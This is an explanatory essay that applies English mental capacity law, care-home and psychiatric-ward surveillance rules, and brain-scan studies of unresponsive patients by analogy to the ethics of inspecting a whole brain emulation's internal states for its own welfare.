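# Mental Capacity Law as a Model for Inspecting an Emulated Mind for Its Own Welfare

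## What does mental capacity law let others do to a person who cannot consent?

Mental capacity law governs decisions about people who cannot make those decisions themselves because of dementia, a brain injury, a learning disability or a passing delirium, for example. It lets others wash, feed, treat, move and sometimes confine such people without their consent, under conditions that protect them. In England and Wales the central statute is the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which came into force in 2007. *Mental Capacity Legislation*, by Jacob and Holland, explains that the Act put into statute principles that courts had developed over many years.

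The Act applies to people aged 16 and over and does not cover software. But some philosophers and neuroscientists think that a computer program might one day have a mind by copying a brain, and that anyone running the program could inspect that mind's internal workings directly. Capacity law is one of the few developed sets of rules on what people may do to a mind for its own good when it cannot consent, though it can be extended to such a program only by analogy.

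### A mind that others can read

A whole brain emulation (or "emulation") is software that reproduces a particular brain's causal workings closely enough that it might have a mind. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) describes making one by scanning a brain in fine detail, building a software model of its physiology, and running the model so that its internal causal structure is essentially the same as the original's.

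*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that matches its target's outputs by any means, and "emulation" for one that matches them through the same internal causal structure. Its example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist would find the memory or report that it was missing.

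Nobody has come close to emulating a person. The most advanced work is in small animals. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. A startup, Eon Systems, claims to have connected an emulated fly brain of more than 125,000 neurons to a simulated body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the connection was the new part, but the company had not released it. By 2025, the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses was about one cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully proofread neurons in it.

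It is also unclear whether a perfect copy would feel anything. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports an objection by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness may depend on the specific hardware of neurons, in which case copying their functional relations would not be enough. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has moral interests. That lower standard suits decisions about inspection, because an emulation may suffer a good deal while its keeper waits for proof that it has a mind.

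Inspecting an emulation means reading its internal states, rather than watching its behaviour or asking it questions. Doctors have to rely heavily on watching and asking their human patients. fMRI and EEG, two standard ways of measuring brain activity from outside the skull, help only so far because they cannot pick out single neurons. An emulation's states are values in a computer's memory, and whoever controls the computer could read all of them at any moment without the emulation's help or knowledge, though working out what the values mean is a separate and harder task. In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg warns that anybody with access to the system could erase or alter an emulation's mental states, or copy it without detection. Chomanski compares the emulation's dependence to a very small child's, except that it may last for the emulation's whole existence and the emulation may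 have an adult's mental powers.

Among people, consent usually makes such a deep intrusion acceptable. Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation named Emma whose makers monitor her thoughts constantly, usually without her knowing, and they list this among ten ways the makers plausibly wrong her. Emma's makers watch her to keep humans safe, but a keeper might inspect an emulation for its own sake. It may be in pain or confused and unable to say so, and looking inside may be the quickest way to find out. The keeper would still lack consent, though, and an emulation too confused to report its pain may also be too confused to agree to the inspection. Hospitals and care homes face a similar problem with human patients and residents every day.

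### The five principles

Section 1 of the Act lists five principles that bind anyone who acts under it.

1. Everyone must assume that a person has capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, unless someone establishes that he lacks it.
2. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help him have failed. The government's explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* give as examples a setting where the person is comfortable, or an expert who can help him express his views.
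3. An unwise decision does not by itself show that a person lacks capacity.
4. Whatever others do or decide for a person who lacks capacity must be in his best interests, which section 4 of the Act ties to a checklist that includes his own wishes, beliefs and values.
5. Before acting, they must consider whether they could achieve the purpose as effectively in a way that restricts his rights and freedom of action less.

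The presumption of capacity, the duty to help and the room for unwise choices come first, and all are meant to leave the decision with the person. Best interests and the less restrictive option apply only when that has failed. A carer who starts by asking what would be good for someone has skipped most of section 1. By analogy, so has an operator who starts by asking whether inspecting the emulation would benefit it. The operator would first have to find out whether the emulation can decide for itself, and explain the proposal to it as well as possible.

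### The test of capacity

Under section 2, a person lacks capacity in relation to a matter if he cannot make the decision for himself at the time because of an impairment of the mind or brain or a disturbance in its functioning. The cause may be permanent or temporary, so both dementia and concussion can count. Someone who cannot decide for another reason, such as pressure from a domineering son, falls outside this definition even if he needs help.

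Under Section 3, a person is able to decide only if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in reaching the decision, and communicate the decision. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of choosing either way and of not choosing.

Parliament made the test fairly easy to pass. A person counts as understanding the information if he can follow an explanation in simple language or pictures. He may still be able to decide even if he can retain the information only for a short period, and he can communicate his decision by sign language or any other means. An assessor may not infer incapacity merely from his age, his appearance, or a condition or habit that invites unjustified assumptions. In legal proceedings, courts decide the question on the balance of probabilities, so incapacity has to be more likely than not.

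The test of capacity applies to one decision at one time, so nobody passes or fails it for life. The official guidance, the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, gives the example of a carer helping someone to dress. The carer can explain the options (getting dressed or staying in nightclothes) and the consequences (going out or staying in all day). A woman who cannot follow a discussion of her medication may easily decide whether to get dressed, and then that decision is hers to make. 39 Essex Chambers (2025), a set of barristers who specialise in this field, point out that Parliament approved the Code and that anyone acting in a professional capacity must by law have regard to it. They add that nobody has updated it since publication, so parts of it no longer match the Act.

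### What section 5 gives a carer

A person who lacks capacity for a decision cannot give the consent that makes ordinary care lawful. Without that consent, dressing them could be battery, locking the car doors with them inside could be false imprisonment, and sharing their medical details could be a breach of confidence. Section 5 puts the carer in the same legal position as if the person had had capacity and had consented.

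The carer is in that position only if certain conditions are met. The act must be connected with the person's care or treatment. Before doing it, the carer must take reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacks capacity in the matter. While doing it, the carer must reasonably believe both that the person lacks capacity and that the act is in the person's best interests. The Act doesn't define "care", but its definition of "treatment" includes diagnostic procedures. Under the Act, then, finding out what is wrong with someone can already count as looking after them, which is the strongest support the Act offers for an argument for inspection.

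The protection goes no further than consent would have gone. According to the explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, consent is no defence to negligence, so a surgeon who carelessly performs a justified operation remains liable. If the person made a valid and applicable advance decision to refuse the treatment while he had capacity, carers must follow it. They must also follow a decision by an attorney the person appointed, or a deputy the court appointed, acting within their authority. If a dispute over such a decision goes to court, staff may meanwhile keep the person alive or prevent a serious deterioration.

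Section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act creates what 39 Essex Chambers' *Law and Guidance in relation to restraint* calls a defence. It gives nobody a general power to examine people who lack capacity. According to the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, section 5 gives no carer more right than another to carry out a task, does not settle who has authority in a given case, and lets nobody consent on the person's behalf. A carer who is challenged must give reasons for the particular act. In one of the Code's scenarios, nursing-home staff may rely on a care plan that covers medication and physiotherapy for a resident, Margaret. Each time they act, they must still try to explain to her what they are doing, and if they think she can now decide, they must stop unless she agrees. Applied to an emulation, this practice would rule out standing permission to read it, because each inspection would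 need its own check on whether the emulation could now decide for itself.

### Restraint

Section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* adds conditions when a carer restrains a person. A carer does this by using or threatening force to do something the person resists, or by restricting the person's liberty of movement, whether or not the person resists. The explanatory notes to the Act give the examples of pulling someone back from a road, fastening a seat belt, and giving sedatives so that treatment can go ahead.

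Section 5 covers restraint only if the carer reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent harm to the person and the restraint is proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. The carer must reduce the restraint if the risk falls. The Code does not allow carers to use restraint just to make their job easier.

The harm must be to the person the carer restrains. Staff who hold back a violent patient to protect a nurse have to rely on the common law, the judge-made law that exists alongside the Act. If a similar rule applied to emulations, section 6 would not help Emma's makers, since they monitor her for the sake of humans. They would need some other justification and could not call the monitoring care.

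### A blood test, step by step

Mr Hale, an invented patient, is 84, lives in a care home and has advanced dementia. Over a month he has lost weight and become unusually thirsty and drowsy. His doctor suspects diabetes and asks a nurse to take blood. When the nurse reaches for his arm, he pulls it away.

He may still be able to refuse despite his dementia, so the nurse has to assume that he can and help him decide. She waits until the morning, when he is more alert, turns off the television, checks his hearing aid, and shows him the needle while his daughter explains in short sentences. If he understands that the test might find a treatable illness, remembers this long enough to weigh it against the needle, and says no, the nurse cannot do the test, even if everyone else in the room thinks his decision is foolish.

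Suppose that he cannot consent. He agrees that he feels unwell, but within seconds he forgets what the needle has to do with the illness, and by the third attempt the nurse has good grounds to believe that his dementia is the reason. She and the doctor then consider his best interests. They ask his daughter what he used to think about needles and doctors, and check whether he has made an advance decision or appointed an attorney. They also consider whether something less intrusive, such as a finger-prick or a urine sample, would answer the question equally well. If only blood from a vein will do, a familiar carer and numbing cream may make force unnecessary.

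If he still pulls away, holding his arm is restraint. Holding it gently for a minute to test for a probable and dangerous illness is likely to satisfy section 6, but having four people pin him to a bed for a routine cholesterol check would not. If the nurse draws an extra tube of blood for a colleague's research, section 5 does not cover it, because it has nothing to do with his care.

The Code describes a closely similar case. Derek, a man with learning disabilities, begins to behave in a challenging way, and his doctor suspects a hormone imbalance. Derek physically resists a blood test. The doctor concludes that it is in Derek's best interests to restrain him briefly for the test, while accepting that the result might be negative and the test unnecessary.

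Derek's case is the part of the Code most relevant to inspection, because it allows force to obtain information that may turn out to be worthless to him. Its scope is arguable, because section 6 requires the restraint to be "necessary" to prevent harm, and a test that finds nothing prevents no harm. The better reading is that necessity and proportionality depend on what the doctor knows at the time, which is why the likelihood of harm matters. On that reading, the justification depends on the signs that prompted the test, and Derek's change of behaviour was such a sign. The scenario does not support testing contented residents in case something turns up. It is also an illustration in official guidance, and a court would start from the words of section 6.

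### Liberty and private life

The Act operates within the European Convention on Human Rights. Under Article 5, the state may take away a person's liberty only on listed grounds and by a lawful procedure. Article 8 protects the right to respect for private and family life, home and correspondence, and the European Court of Human Rights has long read "private life" to include a person's body and personal information. Public authorities may interfere with this right if they act lawfully and proportionately for a purpose such as protecting health.

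Section 5 cannot justify a deprivation of liberty, which is confinement without valid consent for which the state is responsible. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, even a person who lacks capacity may be able to give that consent. Restricting someone's liberty and depriving them of it differ in degree. In *HL v United Kingdom* (2004), which the Code cites, the European Court found a deprivation because health staff had complete and effective control over a man's care and movements, supervised him continuously, and would not have let him leave. Such confinement needs a court order or, in a hospital or care home, an authorisation under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards.

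Taking a sample from Mr Hale and testing it concerns Article 8, while locking the front door of his care home concerns Article 5. Lawful authority to keep him there does not extend to taking the sample. Reading an emulation's states while it carries on undisturbed would resemble taking the sample, or something more intimate. Holding it in a sealed environment so that its keepers could study it would also raise the question of liberty. People may need firmer protection for their mental privacy before any emulation does. Kellmeyer reviews a debate, often called "neurorights", over how to provide that protection as brain–computer interfaces become better at inferring what their users think and intend.

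Section 5 of the Act does not transfer to emulations unless the law changes first, because it only excuses acts that would otherwise be unlawful. The nurse needs that excuse because the law already forbids her to put a needle into Mr Hale without his consent. An operator who reads the memory of his own computer probably breaks no rule that exists for the emulation's benefit, so he does not need the excuse and has no reason to meet its conditions. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* lists proposed rights for conscious, human-like emulations, including a right to conceal one's own internal mental states. The law would have to recognise some right of that sort before an operator had to show that the emulation could not decide for itself, that he read its states for its own good, and that no less intrusive method would have worked as well.

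## How closely may carers watch someone who lacks capacity?

Taking Mr Hale's blood takes a minute, but monitoring him can continue for as long as he lives in the care home and cover nearly everything he does there. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* has no section on monitoring, so carers have to justify each method under the Act's general rules on care and treatment, the Human Rights Act 1998 and data protection law.

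### From bed sensors to cameras that read a pulse

Door and bed sensors show staff only that a door has opened or someone has left his bed. Staff need the resident's consent if he can give it, and otherwise they can rely on section 5. They can usually show that the sensor is in his best interests, because the alternative may be a locked door or a stranger sitting by the bed. The sensor doesn't restrain him, but a care assistant who answers the alarm and steers him back to bed against his will does, so she must also meet the conditions in section 6.

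A GPS tracker in a watch or a shoe can increase someone's freedom. A man with dementia who gets lost may be able to walk to the shops alone if his carers can find him, so section 5 can cover the tracker as the less restrictive option. If staff use it to bring him back every time he passes the gate, they are restricting his movement and section 6 applies.

In one-to-one observation, a member of staff stays within sight or arm's reach of one person, sometimes day and night. The same two sections apply, and staff have more to justify. Supervision this close can also count towards a deprivation of liberty.

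An audio monitor sends sound from the bedroom to the staff desk, which helps if the resident has seizures or cannot reach a call bell. It also picks up what his visitors say. Section 5 concerns the care of the person who lacks capacity, so it does not protect staff who listen to his visitors, and data protection law generally requires the home to tell them about the monitor. CCTV in a bedroom is more intrusive, since staff can see him undress, pray or cry. Section 5 can still protect staff who use it, but the home would need to identify a serious risk that a bed sensor or regular checks could not deal with.

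The main English example of a more advanced system is Oxevision, made for psychiatric wards by Oxehealth (now called LIO). *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives* (Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues, 2024) describes an infrared-sensitive camera on the bedroom wall that measures pulse and breathing at intervals, tracks movement and sends alerts. Staff can view up to 15 seconds of video when they take a reading or answer an alert, but the video is blurred for alerts. Channel 4 News' *The mental health patients being monitored by controversial camera system* reported that 40% of NHS mental health trusts, the public bodies that run these wards, use Oxevision, though other reports say half.

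Many patients on these wards are detained under the Mental Health Act 1983, which allows doctors to treat a detained patient's mental disorder without consent in many circumstances. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and care services in England, therefore has separate checks for detained patients. Under its *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services*, last updated in August 2025, inspectors should check that staff follow the Act's code and consider these patients' views. For all other patients, inspectors should look for consent or a best interests assessment.

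### A DoLS authorisation does not cover the camera

An authorisation under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards (DoLS) relates only to the deprivation of liberty, according to the government's 2008 code of practice for the safeguards. It does not cover everything staff do to a resident inside the building.

The manager therefore has to justify a camera over Mr Hale's bed separately as an act of care, like his blood test. When the local council arranges or pays for his care, the home also has to respect his Convention rights, so the camera must satisfy Article 8.

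The paperwork for an authorisation often describes the monitoring in detail, but the assessor records it as evidence of confinement. Confinement and monitoring don't always occur together. A resident who is free to leave may have a camera in his bedroom that nobody has justified, and a locked ward may have no cameras.

### What the regulators ask for

The CQC's *Using surveillance in your care service* states that a provider using surveillance openly must tell everyone affected, in conversation or through clear notices, and may need their consent. The CQC also expects providers to document that nobody will be disadvantaged for refusing, to record a best interests decision for anyone who cannot consent, and to check regularly that the surveillance is still necessary and proportionate.

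In February 2025 NHS England, which oversees the health service, set out eight principles in its *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*. Providers should protect human rights, obtain consent, give patients equal access to useful technology and involve people who have been inpatients in choosing and testing it. The technology should support relationships between patients and staff and fit each patient's safety plan. Providers should examine the evidence before buying it and measure the results afterwards.

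The principle on consent is the most detailed. Staff first explain to the patient, in a form he can follow, what the device does and what will happen to his data, and ask for his consent. If he lacks capacity, they ask someone with legal power to decide for him, such as an attorney or deputy. If there is no such person, they make a best interests decision with his family, carers or advocate. They must assess him again if his condition changes, and if he regains capacity they need his consent to carry on. His care plan must name the device, give the reason for it and say when staff will next review it. Staff may normally use the data only for his own care.

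Because each decision is personal, NHS England says that a ward must never apply a technology to all its patients as a "blanket approach". By analogy, an operator running a thousand emulations could not read all of them continuously in case one was suffering, but would need a reason to read each one.

NSUN, a network of people who use mental health services, calls the principles a weak appeal to hospitals that obliges nobody to follow them. The principles are not binding, but a hospital that films a patient without a lawful basis may still breach human rights or data protection law. *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (Williamson, 2026) reports that a ruling by the patient complaints watchdog in an Essex inpatient's case raised wider questions about consent and clinical justification. Existing law leaves patients to complain afterwards, which is a lot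 to expect of someone who was too ill to refuse.

### Does the monitoring keep patients safe?

Griffiths and colleagues searched for studies of surveillance technology on mental health wards up to September 2024 and found 32. They rated half of them low quality, and nine had declared conflicts of interest. The results on self-harm, violence, quality of care and cost were weak or inconsistent, and the team concluded that there was not enough evidence that the technology achieves its aims. Nine studies concerned Oxevision, and eight of those were low quality and had declared conflicts of interest, mostly ties to the company that makes it.

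The best-known figure, a 44% fall in bedroom self-harm relative to comparison wards, comes from a study in Coventry of two acute wards with Oxevision and two without. On the wards with cameras, self-harm in bedrooms fell by only 22%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The rest of the 44% reflects a rise in self-harm on the comparison wards. In a *Correction* (2025), Griffiths and colleagues credited the campaign group Stop Oxevision with this criticism. Using comparison wards is right in principle because it allows for changes that affect the whole hospital. But the study did not assign wards at random, and with two on each side, a few very unwell patients could account for much of the difference.

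A second study, on one men's intensive care ward, recorded 244 assaults in the year before Oxevision and 145 in the year after, a fall of 37% after adjusting for occupancy. Assaults in bedrooms, where the cameras were, fell from 42 to 29, which was not statistically significant. Most of the fall therefore happened elsewhere on the ward. Staff may have had more time for those areas, or something else may have changed that year. Without a comparison ward, the researchers could not distinguish between these explanations.

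The predicted savings from cameras on acute wards depend on staff spending less time with patients, and NHS England advises against technology that hospitals bring in specifically to reduce that time. A company-funded model predicted savings of £29,827 a year on an average ward, mainly because staff would spend 20% fewer hours on one-to-one observation. The confidence interval for that 20% ran from a 13% increase in hours to a 36% cut. With one-to-one observation left out of the model, the cameras added £10,633 a year to the ward's costs.

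We can learn little from this about residents like Mr Hale, because the review excluded care homes and dementia wards. Its closest figure comes from another company-funded model, which used data from two wards for older adults where night-time falls in bedrooms dropped by 48% after Oxevision was introduced. That would be a real benefit if it held up, but again there was no comparison group. Research on video monitoring to prevent falls in general hospitals is more encouraging about how patients feel. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention*, a review covering hospitals and aged care, cites a survey in which patients and families found video less intrusive than an observer in the room. But *Fall Prevention Using the Fall TIPS Toolkit and Video‐Based Monitoring*, a 2026 review, found little reporting on how hospitals obtained consent or what patients experienced.

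Newer work on Oxevision has not settled the matter. The campaigners' website, Stop Oxevision, links to a critique of a recent meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones). The campaigners say the meta-analysis found no statistically significant association between the system and four of five measures of patient safety.

### What patients object to, and what providers reply

The one high-quality study of Oxevision interviewed 12 patients and 12 staff at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"* (Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues, 2026) defends the study's finding that most participants considered the system acceptable. It also confirms that some patients felt embarrassed or paranoid about being watched, and that the system failed to detect one patient's deterioration before the patient died. Some of the unease was about physical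 checks, which wake patients up, so a camera can be the gentler choice for someone who wants to sleep.

For other patients it is worse. Channel 4 News' *Why cameras in mental health bedrooms are under scrutiny* interviews an NHS worker, using the name Loretta, who became an inpatient. She says staff used Oxevision after she had refused it, so she dragged her mattress into the shower, the only place out of the camera's view. Oppenheim's *NHS trusts ‘must stop’ filming mental health patients in bedrooms 24/7* reports that Camden and Islington's trust ended its pilot after complaints that constant surveillance was harming survivors of sexual abuse.

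Patients' consent depends on what staff tell them, and staff have given unreliable information. Staff at Broadmoor described reassuring patients that the camera was not recording all the time, but Oppenheim reports that the system recorded continuously and kept the video for 24 to 72 hours. If so, a patient who relied on that reassurance lacked information he needed to decide. Griffiths and colleagues also describe a hospital that sought consent from a carer or the ward's consultant psychiatrist when a patient lacked capacity. Neither can consent for an adult just by holding that role, though both can take part in a best interests decision.

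Families are an imperfect guide to what a patient or resident wants. Local Government Lawyer's *Care watchdog board to consider final report on use of surveillance* cites research from the CQC's earlier debate about care homes that found 90% of families but fewer than half of residents supported cameras.

The Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into the deaths of mental health patients in Essex, has taken evidence on Oxevision and is considering interim recommendations. Channel 4 News reports that the system came up at four people's inquests. One of the four was Elise Sebastian, who was 16. Staff had not checked on her adequately and had muted her monitor. Laura Cozens, LIO's head of patient safety, says the company never designed the system to replace nurses and that hospitals decide how to use it. LBC's *Use of controversial cameras to monitor mental health patients* reports her figure of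 1,774 incidents in which the system helped staff respond to patients who might otherwise have come to serious harm. She may be right about many of them, but we cannot tell from the total how often staff would have noticed anyway, or how often they relied on an alert that never came.

### Watching in secret

On psychiatric wards, the CQC rules out covert use of these camera systems and expects signs showing where the cameras are. In care services more widely, it accepts that hidden cameras or microphones may be appropriate in rare circumstances, for a pressing reason and a short time, such as to investigate a specific allegation. It cannot authorise anyone to hide a camera in a bedroom. The CQC's example is about catching someone doing wrong, so it gives little support to a home that hides a camera because the resident would object to it.

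The closest developed rule concerns medicine that carers hide in food or drink. In *AG v BMBC* (2016), District Judge Bellamy treated the covert medication of a care home resident with dementia as a serious interference with her private life that called for close scrutiny. Carers must first consult health professionals and the family fully. The DoLS authorisation must clearly identify the covert treatment, and there must be reviews both regularly and whenever the medication changes. The resident's representative, who can challenge the authorisation, must take part. Naming the treatment in the authorisation ensures that somebody outside the home knows about it, but does not make it lawful.

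Covert monitoring would reasonably need at least the same safeguards. The person must lack capacity to decide about the monitoring, the need must be serious, and open methods must have failed or be likely to cause more harm. Somebody independent must know, and the plan must end on a set date unless carers can justify it again. A later case shows how hard it is to keep a secret from the patient alone. In 2022 Mr Justice Poole revealed that the Court of Protection, which decides cases under the Act, had allowed carers to give a young woman hormone treatment covertly and had kept this from her mother for about two years. The court had excluded her mother, the relative most likely to challenge the treatment, to keep the secret from the patient.

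A resident can taste hidden medicine and spit it out, which gives his carers some sign of what he wants. He cannot feel a camera, and even one that is openly in place may be secret in effect if he cannot read the sign or forgets being told about it. An emulation would always be in this position, because an operator could read its memory without changing anything it experiences. If the operator said nothing, the emulation would have no chance to refuse, and he might mistake its silence for acceptance. By analogy with the rules for wards, the operator would have to tell the emulation about each inspection in terms it could understand, and treat any inspection he kept from it as carers must treat hidden medicine.

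## Have brains been read for the sake of patients who cannot speak?

Cameras and bed sensors record what a person's body does, so they reveal little about someone who cannot move or speak on purpose after a severe brain injury. Since 2006 neuroscientists have measured brain activity in such patients to look for awareness, which is the closest medicine comes to inspecting a mind for its owner's sake.

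Doctors classify these patients mainly by their behavior in bedside tests. Patients in a coma are neither awake nor aware. Those in the vegetative state, which many doctors now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, open their eyes and have periods of sleep and waking but show no awareness of themselves or their surroundings. Those in the minimally conscious state show a little awareness, perhaps by following a face with their eyes or obeying a simple command. These tests depend on movement, so a patient who understands every word but cannot move will fail them.

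### Imagining tennis

An fMRI scanner detects the changes in blood oxygen that occur when part of the brain works harder. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues used one on a woman whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes how the team asked her to imagine playing tennis, or walking through her house, for 30 seconds at a time, and then to relax. Each time, the appropriate areas of her brain became active, in a pattern that the team could not distinguish from that of healthy volunteers, and the activity stopped when they told her to relax. They concluded that she understood the instructions and was choosing to follow them. The timing supports this conclusion, because hearing the word "tennis" might set off a brief automatic response, but is unlikely to set off one that lasts half a minute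 and ends on request.

In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and others tried the method on 54 patients. Four of the 23 with a vegetative diagnosis could produce the activity on command, as could one of the 31 who were minimally conscious. The team then asked one of the five yes-or-no questions about facts they could check, such as his father's name. He was to imagine tennis for one answer and walking through a house for the other. He answered five of the six questions correctly, and on the sixth the scanner picked up no usable activity.

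A patient who can follow commands in his mind but not with his body has cognitive motor dissociation. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) looked for this condition in 353 adults at six centres, using fMRI, EEG (which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp) or both. Of the 241 who followed no commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed them during a scan or recording.

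Among patients in a coma or vegetative state, the rate works out at about one in five, not the one in four that press reports and some medical papers give. The overall rate was higher because the 241 also included people in a minimally conscious state who could not follow commands but showed other signs of awareness, and they made up about half of the 60. The sample was also far from random. Everyone in it had access to a research centre with the right equipment, and those with long-standing injuries had survived long enough to get there. The rate at individual centres ranged from 2% to 45%, probably because both patients and methods differed.

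Even so, a positive result is strong evidence. The researchers set their statistical thresholds to avoid false positives, and it is hard to see how an unaware brain could follow instructions by keeping up the right activity for minutes. A positive result can also matter a good deal to the patient, and a family deciding whether to continue life support would want to know what it suggests about recovery. In *Can she hear me?*, Hawkins (2026), a specialist in palliative care for brain injuries, reports a study that followed up unresponsive patients a year later. Those with the condition were over four times more likely than the others to manage without a carer for at least eight hours a day.

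These experiments only partly resemble inspection, because the patient has to hear a request, understand it and decide to cooperate. The scanner gives him a way to answer. The researchers learn whether he is imagining tennis, but not what else he is thinking. An operator who read an emulation's memory without its help could not fairly cite this work as a precedent, because Owen's team did nothing like that. The closer comparison would be an operator who found that an emulation had lost control of its simulated voice and limbs, and looked inside for a signal that it could send on purpose.

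### A blank scan proves very little

Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who did follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside. Only 43 of them (38%) followed commands in the scan or recording, so the method missed more than 60% of patients already known to be aware. In the centres' earlier trials with small groups of healthy volunteers, between 70% and 100% produced a detectable response, so the test can miss healthy people too.

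Patients who can follow commands probably fail these tests for several reasons. Imagining tennis for 30 seconds, repeatedly, takes more memory and concentration than squeezing a hand once. Patients' alertness rises and falls over a day. The strict thresholds that keep out false positives also discard weak but genuine responses. The two methods agreed hardly more often than they would by chance, so a patient who fails on one may pass on the other. Hawkins describes an earlier fMRI study in which three patients failed to show that they could follow commands. One of them later recovered enough to tell the researchers that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

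Hawkins concludes that doctors should presume consciousness in every such patient, whatever the scan shows, because denying a conscious person's personhood is worse than attributing it to someone who is unconscious. This presumption has very few drawbacks when it guides how doctors speak to patients and handle them, but she accepts that it has more when it guides treatment, because strong painkillers can cause drowsiness and hinder rehabilitation. Some families would also be distressed to learn that their relative may be conscious.

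An emulation's operator would not face weak signals, but he would still have to know which pattern of values counts as following a command. An emulation that produced no such pattern might be unaware, confused, exhausted or unwilling, so he should be slow to conclude from the missing pattern that he can stop worrying about the emulation.

### Asking a patient whether he is in pain

After the 2010 study, Owen's team planned to ask patients questions whose answers nobody could check, most obviously whether they were in pain. The BBC's *Vegetative patient Scott Routley says 'I'm not in pain'* reports that in 2012 they asked Routley, a 39-year-old Canadian who had seemed vegetative since a car accident 12 years earlier. Over several scans, his brain activity showed him choosing his answers, and he indicated that he was not in pain. The BBC described this as the first time such a patient had given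 an answer relevant to his own care. Bedside tests still suggested he was vegetative, but his neurologist of ten years said the scans overturned all the earlier behavioural assessments. His parents had always believed he was conscious, but medical staff had never accepted it.

Routley's answer is probably the best evidence about welfare that anyone has obtained in this way, but it covered only his pain on the day he was asked, not whether he was bored, lonely or frightened. Owen hoped next to ask patients about things that could improve their lives, such as their entertainment or when staff washed and fed them. But he said in Scientific American's *Brain scan allows unconscious patient to communicate* that being able to answer yes or no did not show that a patient was competent to decide whether to live or die. By the same reasoning, an emulation's "yes" to an inspection would not show that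 it understood what it was agreeing to.

Hawkins thinks doctors have paid too little attention to the simpler uses of brain scanning. By her figures, about 60% of patients with the condition will not recover even partial independence, and 15% to 30% will never regain consciousness in the ordinary sense. She argues that these patients would benefit from a way to express their needs or communicate with their families, even if it never changed their prognosis. She also points out that they tire quickly and their attention wanders, so only a few could give informed consent through a scanner.

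### Reading pain without asking

Some studies look for feelings without the patient's cooperation. *Emotional Processing of Personally Familiar Faces in the Vegetative State* describes how researchers showed patients pictures of people they knew and recorded their brain responses. Areas that process faces and emotion became active, but the paper does not treat this as unequivocal evidence that the patients felt anything, because a brain may process a face without any experience of seeing it. The researchers therefore also asked the patients to imagine the faces, which required their cooperation. Two showed activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and one of them also showed activity in an area that specialises in faces. The paper claims covert awareness only for that patient.

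Newborn babies raise the same difficulty, since they cannot describe pain or follow instructions. EEG picks up a distinctive burst of brain activity shortly after a nurse pricks a baby's heel for a blood sample. In a randomised trial published in the *Lancet* in 2010, Rebeccah Slater and colleagues gave newborns either a sugar solution, a common remedy for such pain, or plain water before the prick. The babies who had sugar scored lower on a standard pain scale, which relies largely on facial expression, but their bursts of brain activity were not significantly smaller. Sugar may calm a baby's face without reducing the pain, or it may relieve the unpleasantness of pain while the burst reflects something else. The recording alone cannot show which explanation is right, because researchers first identified the burst by linking it to events they already assumed were painful.

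The same dispute affects adults with brain injuries. In 1994 an American task force concluded that patients in a persistent vegetative state could not be conscious of pain, because they had lost the necessary functions of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Other scientists, Hawkins notes, think this overstates the cortex's importance and that deeper structures can support pain and fear. Two doctors with the same perfect scan could therefore disagree about whether the patient was suffering. The same disagreement would arise over an emulation, and better access to its states would not resolve it.

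### PC's case

The English Court of Appeal considered the question of pain in *PC, Re* (2024). The case concerned a woman whose heart stopped in 2020, when she was 31, leaving her brain without oxygen for about 30 minutes. She was at the lowest end of the minimally conscious state and could not communicate. She often cried, moaned and grimaced, and painkillers and antidepressants reduced but did not end this. The NHS body that arranged her care asked the Court of Protection to declare that feeding her through a tube was no longer in her best interests. Her mother opposed this and wanted an adjournment for more investigation of her daughter's awareness.

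The expert in the case was Derick Wade, a professor of neurological rehabilitation who had helped to write the national guidance. In his first report he thought it very unlikely that PC was feeling pain. Two weeks before the hearing he circulated a paper in which he moved towards the opposite view. He now thought that there was no convincing evidence that unconscious people cannot feel pain, and that a lack of activity in the brain's networks cannot prove that they feel none. The judge found that whether PC could feel pain was the only real medical uncertainty and that further assessment would not resolve it. He decided that continuing to feed her was not in her best interests, and the Court of Appeal refused her mother permission to challenge the decision.

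The judge was right that no test could have settled the matter, but doctors act on inconclusive tests every day, and a scan that raised or lowered the probability of pain might still have been useful. In PC's case, though, it is hard to see what a scan would have changed. Staff were already treating her for pain because she behaved as if she were in pain and the drugs seemed to help. If a scan had shown that she was more aware than anyone thought, it would also have suggested that she was more aware of whatever made her cry.

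The courts have not decided whether a patient like PC should have a scan. Her mother's barrister asked Wade about covert awareness, using one of Owen's papers, but never proposed to scan her. The Court of Appeal held that the judge therefore did not need to deal with the issue. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The Court of Appeal, life-sustaining treatment and ‘covert consciousness’* adds that a refusal of permission to appeal sets no wider precedent. A family that asked for a scan, named an expert and explained how the result would affect the decision would be in a stronger position.

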